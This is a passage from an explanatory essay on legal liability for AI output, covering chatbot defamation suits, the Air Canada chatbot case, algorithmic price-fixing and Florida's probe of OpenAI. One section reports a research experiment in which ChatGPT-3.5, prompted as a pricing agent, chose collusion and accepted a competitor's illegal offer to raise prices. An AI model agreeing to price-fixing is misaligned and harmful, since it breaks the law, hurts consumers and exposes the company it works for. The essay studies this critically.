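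The required fault depends on who the claimant is. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that public officials must prove "actual malice", a rule it later extended to other public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, typically by publishing it despite serious doubts. The term does not refer to spite. The claimant must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than is usual in civil cases. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court let states set a lower standard for private individuals, as long as they still required some fault. Most states chose negligence.

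The fault must also be the defendant's own or that of someone it is legally responsible for. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who writes about AI and libel, noted on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that the company must have the guilty knowledge, "not the AI". Under a human-equivalence clause, a court would instead imagine a person in the tool's place. A person who made up the locked-car story would know it was false, so the court could find actual malice in both answers. The constitutional test concerns the state of mind of the people at the company, who had not heard of the day-care centre before 1 March.

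### The cases so far

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted nine American suits over AI output by June 2026. The two newest allege that an AI system overstated accusations in published documents, which is a common complaint against newspapers. Most of the earlier suits concern outright invention. As of autumn 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*.

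#### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary included a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl was suspicious, partly because the suit was more recent than ChatGPT's training data, and within ninety minutes he knew the accusation was false. Walters still sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

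In May 2025 the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds, described in Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025). First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, having seen repeated warnings, would not have taken the answer as fact, and Riehl himself had not believed it. Second, Walters did not show that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher would have taken, and argued instead that it was negligent to release a system known to invent things. The judge answered that this would amount to strict liability. She also found no actual malice, because OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters did not rebut him. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

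Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach much about future ones. The day-care owner's case would be far stronger, since the parents believed what they read and she can put a figure on her losses. He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice, because a company of its size largely sets that practice.

#### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta over false chatbot output that placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise on political bias in its chatbot, so no court ruled on the claim.

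His suit against Google has gone further. It lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including false reports that he had sexually assaulted women and had shot a man in the leg. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit, relying mainly on the timing of the statements (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Starbuck had complained publicly about an earlier Google chatbot in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after those letters. If the letters identified the same falsehoods, and the people responsible for the output read the letters and did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice. The judge did not know what the letters contained, but under Delaware law a claim needs only a possibility of success to survive a motion to dismiss.

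The same lenient standard helped Starbuck with much weaker allegations. He alleges that Google's AI "admitted" to giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and to having an engineered bias against him. Google replied that he could hardly claim the system habitually produces falsehoods and then rely on its output. Adams declined to disregard the admissions before the parties had exchanged evidence. At trial they should count for little unless Google's records support them, because a chatbot can make up usage figures, just as it can make up criminal convictions.

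Adams also held that Delaware law does not require proof that any reader believed the statements. That removes one of the grounds on which Walters lost. Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the decision does not settle that point.

#### Keene and Wolf River

James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries it displays with search results. He alleges that in May 2025 they described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In September 2026 the judge let part of the case proceed and treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene, as a limited public figure, must prove actual malice. His amended complaint of 14 October relies on Google having been notified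 of the false statements. He says that he complained repeatedly from May 2025, that Google apologised privately, and that false statements kept appearing until late September 2026. Some repeated the claim about a life sentence, while others called him a gun dealer or a drug "kingpin".

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have the strongest facts. According to PPC Land, the company noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said Google had told them about a lawsuit by the state attorney general, though no government had ever sued the company. One cancelled contract was worth $150,000. The complaint alleges that none of the pages Google linked to contained the accusation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls the case "considerably stronger" than some earlier ones because Wolf River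 appears to be a private figure with measurable losses. The only significant ruling so far is procedural. In January 2026, a federal judge returned the case to state court because Google had moved it too late.

#### Munich

A German court went further on 28 May 2026, ordering Google to stop spreading claims from its AI Overviews that linked two Munich publishing companies to fraudulent schemes. A search on 10 February had produced much the same answer after the companies sent a formal warning, according to PPC Land. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this and called the overview "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content", as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling was not final. German courts can issue such an order without finding fault, so the ruling is a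 poor guide to whether an American claimant would receive damages.

| Case | Status | What the ruling turned on |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | Reader's belief, with help from disclaimers; lack of fault; lack of damages |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Settled, August 2025 | No ruling |
| Wolf River v. Google | Returned to state court, January 2026 | A missed deadline |
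| Munich publishers v. Google | Order against Google, May 2026; not final | How a reader would understand the overview |
| Starbuck v. Google | Dismissal denied, July 2026 | Possible fault after notice; disclaimers left for later |
| Keene v. Google | Partly proceeding; new complaint, October 2026 | Disclaimer a disputed fact |

### Whether a warning is enough

Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". The comparison is apt. A person who passes on a damaging rumour does not generally escape liability by adding that it may be untrue, because the listener may still believe it.

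A warning can nevertheless affect how a reader understands a statement. Riehl had specific reasons to doubt the answer he received. The father in Tucson had only a warning that appears under every answer, which could not help him tell the false accusation from a correct address. The links to news articles also suggested that someone had reported the story. Goldman observes that disclaimers would end this kind of lawsuit if they were enough to defeat liability. Courts would do better to treat them as one part of the context. Adams postponed the issue until there is evidence of what users saw, which allows this approach.

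New York's legislature tried to make such warnings compulsory. In 2024 Meta's chatbot generated false sexual harassment allegations against several state legislators, including Assembly member Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the sponsor of S7263. They responded with a bill requiring every generative AI system to display a clear notice that its output "may be inaccurate". It passed almost unanimously, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and that Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied her.

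Hochul gave constitutional and practical reasons. The bill covered all generative AI "regardless of context", including artistic work that nobody would read as fact, so it might have violated free-speech protections. This is a fair objection to requiring an accuracy warning on a tool for writing fairy tales, but a weaker objection to requiring one on a search tool, and a narrower bill could have treated the two differently. Vanel hopes to negotiate a compromise in 2027.

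The bill would have done little for the day-care owner, because the false accusation against her already came with a warning. It might have hurt people like her by giving companies a government-approved disclaimer to cite in court. S7263 avoids that problem by stating that telling users they are dealing with a chatbot is not a defence.

### Author, publisher, distributor or manufacturer

A company sued over a user's post can often rely on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided, but nobody else provided the story about the locked car. Perault, in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, argues that the law does not protect some uses of generative AI, and Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, discuss why it does not protect AI-generated content. Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley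 conclude more cautiously in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that protection depends on a system's technical design. A tool that only quotes a web page word for word has a better claim to protection than one that composes its own summary.

Without Section 230, a court has to decide what kind of defendant the company resembles, and one possibility is an author. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) describes a chatbot's output as content that "feels authored, although no human wrote it", and the Munich court came close to treating Google this way. The comparison works well for deciding whose statement it is, but badly for deciding fault. American courts accept fabrication as evidence of actual malice because a human author who makes up a story knows he has done so. Adams mentioned Google's allegedly fabricated sources on this basis.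 But if a model invents a source without anyone at the company knowing, that is much weaker evidence of what those people believed.

A newspaper publisher is a closer match in some ways, because it can be liable for words that its owners did not write. But an editor normally reads an article before it is published, and nobody reviews a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. A court could treat that lack of review as negligence whenever an answer is false, but this would come close to the strict liability that the *Walters* judge rejected. It could instead examine the precautions the company built into the system. In the day-care case, the owner would argue that a reasonable company would have automatically checked the answer against the two linked articles and withheld an accusation that appeared in neither.

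Bookshops, news-stands and other distributors receive more protection. They are generally liable only if they knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory, so a complaint can expose them to liability. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Volokh similarly proposed that once someone shows an AI company that its system is inventing a particular accusation, the company should take reasonable steps to block it, and that failing to do so could amount to actual malice. He also argued that private people with proven losses should be able to sue over negligent design, for example if a company failed to check for invented quotations.

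Notice gives the company's employees something definite to know. But an accusation is harder to remove from a model than a book is from a bookshop, because the model can express it in endless ways. In Keene's allegations, for example, the statements changed between 2025 and 2026. Blocking a person's name altogether is cruder but easier. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped responding when it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false report that he had gone to prison for bribery. Such a filter also hides true information and affects everyone with the same name. A dishonest politician could exploit a notice rule by complaining about accurate reports, so the company needs time to check complaints, and the complainant should have to provide some evidence.

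Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley urged courts to consider which design choices their rulings encourage. A rule based only on what a company knows could reward it for making complaints difficult to submit. American law already partly addresses this, because deliberately avoiding the truth can count as actual malice.

The remaining comparison is with the maker of a defective product. Brown, in *Bots Behaving Badly*, suggests using product liability either as a separate claim or to assess fault within a defamation claim. The separate claim faces serious obstacles, since product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and a court would probably apply the constitutional limits on defamation whatever the claimant called her case. Brown's other suggestion is more promising because it would let the owner show carelessness by identifying a practical design, such as the check against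 linked articles, that would have prevented the error.

The results for the day-care owner, as a private figure, would be roughly as follows.

| The company resembles | First family, before her letter | Second family, after her letter |
|---|---|---|
| An author | Owes $12,000 if the court attributes to it what a human inventor would have known | The same, with stronger evidence of fault |
| A publisher | Owes $12,000 if a reasonable company would have checked the answer | Probably owes $12,000 for ignoring her proof |
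| A distributor | Owes nothing | Owes $12,000 if it had time to act |
| A product maker | Owes $12,000 if a practical safer design would have caught the error and the court accepts this kind of loss | The same |

If she were a state senator, she would have to prove actual malice under every comparison. She would probably recover nothing for the first answer, and her claim over the second answer would depend on who read the letter and what they did about it.

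### Why Rhode Island left defamation out

The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill, H 8052, gives no reason for excluding defamation, but there is a strong constitutional reason to do so. The bill makes developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", while *Gertz* forbids defamation liability without fault. The bill's presumption about mental states would create another conflict, because it would let a court presume actual malice on the ordinary civil standard of proof, and from an imagined person's knowledge instead of that of the people responsible at the company. Leaving defamation out avoids a constitutional challenge that could delay the rest of the bill.

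Strict liability could also suppress true speech. Developers might block accurate answers about a politician's conviction or a builder's record of fraud, just as the car dealer might stop its agent from answering questions about accidents.

The exclusion is awkward, though, for a bill based on the idea that replacing a person with software should not reduce a victim's rights. Suppose the agent in the piano case had falsely told the music teacher that a local removal firm stole from its customers, and the firm lost a job as a result. The teacher could recover her loss under the bill, but the firm could not recover the value of the job. If an employee had told the same lie while doing his work, his employer would probably have to compensate the firm.

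Supporters of including defamation could cite *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), a privacy case in which the Supreme Court upheld a newspaper publisher's liability for a reporter's knowing falsehoods. The publisher's managers did not need to know about them. But the law there attributed a real person's fault to his employer, while the fault would be hypothetical with an AI system. A legislature could instead require developers to act on well-supported complaints, at least where a private person has lost money. That rule would be easier to defend under the Constitution, but it would judge the company's own conduct and no longer need the comparison with a human.

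The exclusion in H 8052 also has a gap because it appears only in the sentence that creates liability. The bill's absolute defences could therefore still defeat an ordinary defamation claim, as they would the negligence claim in the hidden tumour case. Suppose a model repeats a false newspaper report that any careful researcher would have trusted, and the developer ignores a letter proving that the newspaper had retracted it. If the victim sued the developer for ignoring the letter, the developer could argue that the model had been as careful as a human researcher.

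## Fraud, deception and price-fixing

Defamation law protects the people a chatbot talks about, but the customers who talk to it depend mostly on fraud law and consumer-protection law. A customer who sues for fraud generally has to prove that the seller made a false statement about something important, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and meant her to rely on it. She must also prove that she relied on it and lost money. Under consumer-protection law, the effect of the words matters most. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, adopted a policy in 1983 under which a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision.

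In the car dealer's case, the fraud claim depended on whether the agent had read the repair report, opened the wrong file or checked nothing. Under the FTC's standard, the result is the same in all three situations, because "No accidents" would mislead a reasonable buyer regardless of why the agent wrote it. A court can therefore compare the software to a human salesman without imagining what the salesman was thinking. It hardly needs the comparison, since the message is part of the dealer's own sales practice whether a person or software wrote it.

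The remedies are often weaker, though. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the state laws that let them sue vary widely. Some require knowledge or intent for particular claims, which brings back the problem the FTC's standard avoids.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a misleading chatbot rests on negligence, which requires carelessness but not dishonesty. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to Hong and Foster, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, the site's chatbot wrote that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare before the flight or within 90 days after it. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund on 17 November.

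The airline refused because it did not allow applications after the trip. It admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", as Business Law Today reports, but pointed out that it had also linked to the page with the correct rule. Moffatt claimed the difference between the two fares, which Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* puts at $880.

In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal reasoned that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it negligently gave an inaccurate answer through the chatbot, and that Moffatt lost money by relying on that answer.

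In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the claim "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024). The tribunal considered the chatbot just a part of the airline's website.

The airline's other argument was that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. This argument is more likely to come up again, because most companies can point to a link or a warning. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. The comparison with a human supports this, since a passenger who asks a clerk at the ticket desk about refunds does not expect to have to check the answer in the airline's rule book.

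The decision does not bind other courts, and it may not say much about newer chatbots. Moffatt used the airline's chatbot almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have been following a script that someone at the airline had approved. Carelessness is easier to show when a script contains a mistake than when a language model receives the correct policy and still invents a 90-day period. Mark Walters ran into this difficulty when he could not identify a precaution that OpenAI should have taken. Under the FTC's standard, the cause of the mistake would not matter, because the answer would mislead a reasonable passenger either way.

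### Bills on misleading chatbots

Utah passed a law soon after the *Moffatt* decision that rules out an argument like Air Canada's. Since 1 May 2024, a company accused of breaking the consumer-protection laws enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection has been barred from arguing in its defence that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. The law does not replace proof of knowledge or intent where an offence requires it. Utah's Consumer Sales Practices Act lists acts that count as deceptive when a supplier commits them "knowingly or intentionally". If a shop's chatbot invents a discount and nobody at the shop knows, the shop cannot blame the chatbot, but the state may still have to prove that the shop acted knowingly.

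Legislators in several other states have proposed making companies pay for financial losses when a customer-service chatbot gives materially misleading information, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. The article describes the Air Canada case as a reference point for these legislators.

Illinois HB 3021, introduced in 2025, would make it an unlawful practice to do business with a consumer through a chatbot that the consumer could reasonably mistake for a human, unless the company clearly says it is not one. Asking what would be illegal if a human did it cannot produce this rule, because a human clerk does not deceive customers who take the clerk for a human. The bill would not have helped Moffatt, who was misled by the chatbot's answer, not by a belief that a human had given it.

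HB 5044, the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), is much broader. Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz introduced it on 10 February 2026. It would treat chatbots as products and make anyone who creates, distributes or offers one liable for any injury it causes a user, "regardless of whether the chatbot provider exercised all reasonable care". It does not require a false statement. A passenger in Moffatt's position might recover under it, but the bill does not define "injury", and product liability traditionally excludes purely financial loss. If the bill covers such losses, it would be stricter on software than the law is on people. An airline has a defence if its clerk checked carefully and still gave a wrong answer, because the clerk was not negligent, but it would have no such defence if its chatbot made the mistake.

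### A guy named Bob

Price-fixing is unlawful because of the agreement, even if nobody lies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree on prices break it automatically, and a court will not consider whether their prices were fair. Companies risk fines of $100 million or more, and managers risk up to ten years in prison.

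The best-known human comparison in this field comes from Maureen Ohlhausen, acting chairman of the FTC in 2017. Some scholars had warned that pricing software would let companies collude undetected. Ohlhausen (2017), in *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?*, considered this a bit alarmist and asked her audience to replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". Bob is not allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from all the competitors in a market and then tell each of them what to charge. If that is wrong for Bob, she concluded, "then it probably isn't ok for an algorithm to do it either".

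Suppose three landlords in a small town compete for the same tenants and charge about $1,500 a month. Each landlord privately tells Bob how many empty flats they have and what rent they would accept. Bob advises all three to ask for $1,600 and not to worry about a few empty flats, because the others will be asking for the same rent. The landlords never speak to each other, but Bob has coordinated their rents as a meeting would have. Antitrust lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with Bob as the hub. The same reasoning applies if the landlords send their figures to a program instead. Ohlhausen mentions a 1993 case in which the US Department of Justice accused airlines of using a shared computerised fare system to signal to each other, and the court had little difficulty dealing with the technology.

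The test works well here because it does not depend on Bob's state of mind. But what Bob may lawfully do is less obvious than the example suggests, so Ohlhausen was sensible to include the word "probably". A consultant who reads public advertisements and advises each landlord separately has done nothing wrong. Even if Bob uses confidential figures, American courts generally want evidence that the landlords agreed with each other, rather than each simply hiring the same adviser.

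### RealPage

The largest dispute over a real-life Bob concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers in January 2025. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products used confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The government accused the landlords of unlawfully agreeing to share this information and to use software that aligned their prices. It also alleged that built-in limits called "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents.

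The states allege that RealPage used several strategies to get property managers to accept its recommended prices automatically, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). This allegation counters a defense RealPage could raise, that it only made recommendations.

The Justice Department settled with RealPage in November 2025. The company did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported, but it accepted detailed limits on its software:

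- When the software recommends a rent, it generally may not use confidential data from competing properties.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least twelve months old and do not come from active leases.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend.

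The comparison with Bob explains only part of the settlement's rule on training. A human consultant who once worked for a competing landlord cannot forget what he learned, but his knowledge of last year's rents does little harm to this year's tenants. The settlement treats the models in much the same way. However, it uses a period of twelve months because that is the most common length of a lease, and the comparison with Bob could not have supplied that figure.

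A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in 2026, according to WSOC-TV. RealPage then argued that the settlement left the states nothing to sue over. The states disputed this, as Law360 reported in *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The court refused to dismiss their case around the end of September, so nine states are still suing.

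Renters had brought their own class actions in Tennessee. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court there approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026. The money is for people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who is right, so after four years there is still no final ruling on whether RealPage, in Bob's role, broke the law.

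### California's AB 325

California has written something close to the Bob test into its main antitrust law, the Cartwright Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amendment, AB 325, on 6 October 2025, and it took effect in 2026. The bill's author, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, made the comparison in a statement from her office (2025): "Whether you're sitting in person or using technology, price fixing is cheating."

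The law prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing someone into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends. The definition, as quoted by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, covers "any methodology" that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. Software is only one example, so a method that a person works through by hand might also qualify.

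This is less than Aguiar-Curry first proposed. An early draft would have banned pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' confidential data, but the legislature dropped that provision, according to Morgan Lewis (2025). A tenant could have won under that provision by showing what data the software used, but the enacted text requires her to prove a conspiracy or coercion as well. A commentator on Mondaq therefore doubts that the new prohibitions add much to existing law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) says the bill "clarifies" the law.

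AB 325's change to court procedure may matter more. Morgan Lewis writes that in federal court, people alleging an antitrust conspiracy generally have to plead facts that exclude the possibility that each company acted independently. That is hard for a tenant who has seen only her own rent. AB 325 requires only that her complaint make a conspiracy plausible, so more cases should reach discovery, when companies have to hand over their records.

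### High prices without an agreement

Ohlhausen began her speech with three petrol stations in a desert town in 1970. One owner raises his price by five cents every Monday morning, waits to see what happens and lowers it again at ten o'clock. If the other owners eventually follow him and the higher price lasts, drivers pay more, but nobody has broken the law, because the owners have only read each other's signs. Her practical reason for allowing this is that a court cannot sensibly order a business to ignore its competitors' public prices, and trying to do so would lead to government price control. She adds that the owners may buy binoculars to read the signs more easily, and she sees little difference between binoculars and pricing software that a single company uses to watch the market.

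But software can make this kind of coordination much more stable. Suppose two stations buy petrol at $3.00 a gallon and each sells 1,000 gallons a day at $3.50, earning $500. If one cuts its price to $3.40 and the other takes a day to notice, the first might sell all 2,000 gallons and earn $800. Once the other matches the cut, each earns $400 a day. The first station gains $300 on the first day and loses $100 on each day after that, so an owner short of cash might well try it. But if the other station's software matches the cut within a minute, the gain shrinks to about 20 cents. A program that experiments with prices will learn that discounts reduce profit, and both stations can stay at $3.50 without exchanging a message.

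In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated competition between self-learning pricing programs. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the others responded with a temporary price war and then gradually returned to high prices.

The Bob test does not find a violation in this situation, because no one fills Bob's role. If a court replaced each program with a person, it would find two people watching each other's price signs, which is lawful. Harrington reaches the same conclusion about section 1 of the Sherman Act in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Price-Setting Agents*. AB 325 does not help either because, as Paul Weiss points out, it covers only shared algorithms, not a company's own pricing tools.

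The comparison assumes that software should be allowed to do this if people are, but the reasons for allowing it in people may not apply to software. Ohlhausen thought that coordination without an agreement usually breaks down, for example because companies can offer secret discounts or their products differ. Software that reacts faster and monitors the market more closely could remove some of those obstacles. A remedy may also be easier to find, since a court cannot change how a station owner thinks but could order a company to stop using a program that tests show will keep prices high.

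Harrington argues for making such collusion unlawful, and has suggested using section 5 of the FTC Act, which does not require an agreement. But honest competitors also match each other's discounts, so a badly written rule could make companies afraid to cut prices.

A proposed class action over petrol prices may soon test the boundary. California drivers filed it in June 2026, accusing station operators including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP of using an AI pricing tool to inflate prices, according to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026). The tool resembles the Bob example if it pooled the operators' confidential data, but is closer to the binoculars example if it only helped each operator follow public prices.

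### A chatbot that accepts an illegal offer

A pricing agent that can send emails could also collude by explicitly agreeing on prices with a competitor. In *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?*, Asil and Wollmann imagine two competing companies, one of which lets a language model set its prices. Without its own manager's knowledge, the model emails the other company's manager and offers to raise its prices by 20 percent if he raises his, and he agrees. Two human managers who exchanged these messages could both go to prison.

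Asil and Wollmann questioned ChatGPT-3.5 in July 2023 to find out whether a model would do this. They told it to act as "PricingGPT", a system built to maximise a company's profits in a market with two sellers, and to assume it could use the internet and send emails. When they asked for a single strategy, it chose the "Collusive Pricing Strategy". It correctly explained that collusion raises prices and harms consumers, and that most countries consider it illegal and unethical. In another test, they posed as the competitor's manager, proposed that both companies raise prices by 20 percent and asked for a yes or no. It replied, "I accept the proposal to increase prices by 20%."

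The results varied. In one session the model answered that it had no authority to accept offers, and in another it recommended negotiating without breaking antitrust law. The article does not report how often each answer occurred. The prompt also made agreement likely, because it stated that both companies would benefit and did not mention the law. The experiment involved no real prices. It shows that a widely used model could accept an illegal offer in plain words, but not how often a company's pricing agent would do so. The article appeared in volume 3, number 1 of *The University of Chicago Business Law Review* (2024), and the model it tested is now several generations old.

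#### Whether there was an agreement

The legal argument is more durable. Asil and Wollmann start from *American Tobacco v. United States* (1946), in which the Supreme Court held that an unlawful agreement requires "a unity of purpose" and can be found in an exchange of words. Courts judge assent by what the parties communicated, not by their private reservations, so on this view the emails are enough to establish an agreement.

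Asil and Wollmann argue that software can agree to fix prices, because antitrust law puts substance over form and companies would otherwise have a reason to let software do their colluding. They also borrow Alan Turing's argument that we judge whether other people think by how they respond, and could judge machines the same way. Their most persuasive comparison is with contract law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. It would be odd if a company could enforce the sales contracts its software made but avoid responsibility for the software's price-fixing agreements.

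That Act treats the software as a tool of the company that uses it. A court could do the same here and find an agreement between the two companies without deciding whether a model can itself agree to anything. It would have good reason to, because Section 1 does not cover a company acting alone. If there was nobody on the other side of the emails, the human manager who knowingly accepted the offer would also escape liability.

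#### Whether it was a crime

For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove intent. In *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that knowledge of the probable anticompetitive effects can be enough. Asil and Wollmann argue that the model had this knowledge, since it could describe what collusion does to prices. They answer the objection that software has no mind with two comparisons. Courts have convicted corporations on the combined knowledge of several employees, and the law holds psychopaths responsible although they do not absorb moral rules. The company would then be liable for the model's crime, as it would be for a crime an employee committed in the course of his work and at least partly for its benefit.

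This part of the argument is weaker. A model's ability to define collusion when asked does not show that it used that knowledge when it decided to accept the offer. The comparison with psychopaths assumes that the defendant knows what he is doing, which is the point in dispute. The corporate cases, like the Bank of New England's, still depend on what human employees did or knew. That includes *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), also cited by Asil and Wollmann, where a court upheld a company's conviction although no individual employee had been convicted.

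Prosecutors would have a much easier case against the competitor's manager, who read the offer, understood it and raised his prices. His employer would be liable for his crime in the usual way. The uncertainty is mostly about the company whose model sent the first email. Customers could still sue that company for three times their losses, and would need to prove the agreement but not criminal intent.

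## Helping with crimes: the Florida investigation and proposal

When a pricing agent accepts an illegal offer, its message is part of the crime. A chatbot's answers can also help a person commit a crime later. Under accomplice liability, a human who helps, encourages or counsels another person's crime is guilty of that crime. In 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began investigating whether OpenAI is criminally responsible for answers ChatGPT gave before a shooting.

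### From investigation to proposal

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder and attempted murder, and intend to seek the death penalty. According to the state, he had asked ChatGPT about weapons, busy times on campus and the attention that shootings receive.

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026 (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). On 21 April, after prosecutors had reviewed the chat logs, he opened a criminal investigation. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). He acknowledged that ChatGPT is not a person, but said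 his office still had to examine whether the corporation was culpable (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*).

OpenAI denied responsibility. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a spokeswoman as saying that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She also said the company had shared information with the police and was cooperating. Later that month, Uthmeier extended the investigation to the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students, because the main suspect had also used ChatGPT.

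On 1 June the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" killers, but it relies mainly on consumer-protection law, which requires much less proof about the company's state of mind. A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

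OpenAI moved the suit to federal court, but in September a federal judge found that the court lacked jurisdiction and sent the suit back to state court, according to Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, Law360 reported in *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

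On 8 September, Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. The proposal would cover companies that own, control or distribute a system, including those with practical control over it. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's business in Florida. His office did not publish a bill or specify what a company would have to know or intend, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Legislators will not consider a bill before March 2027 unless the governor or legislature calls a special session, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

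In mid-November, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the request for an order as pending. Uthmeier had announced no charges against OpenAI and released no bill text. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so any charge over the 2025 shooting would have to rest on existing law.

### What Florida requires of a human helper

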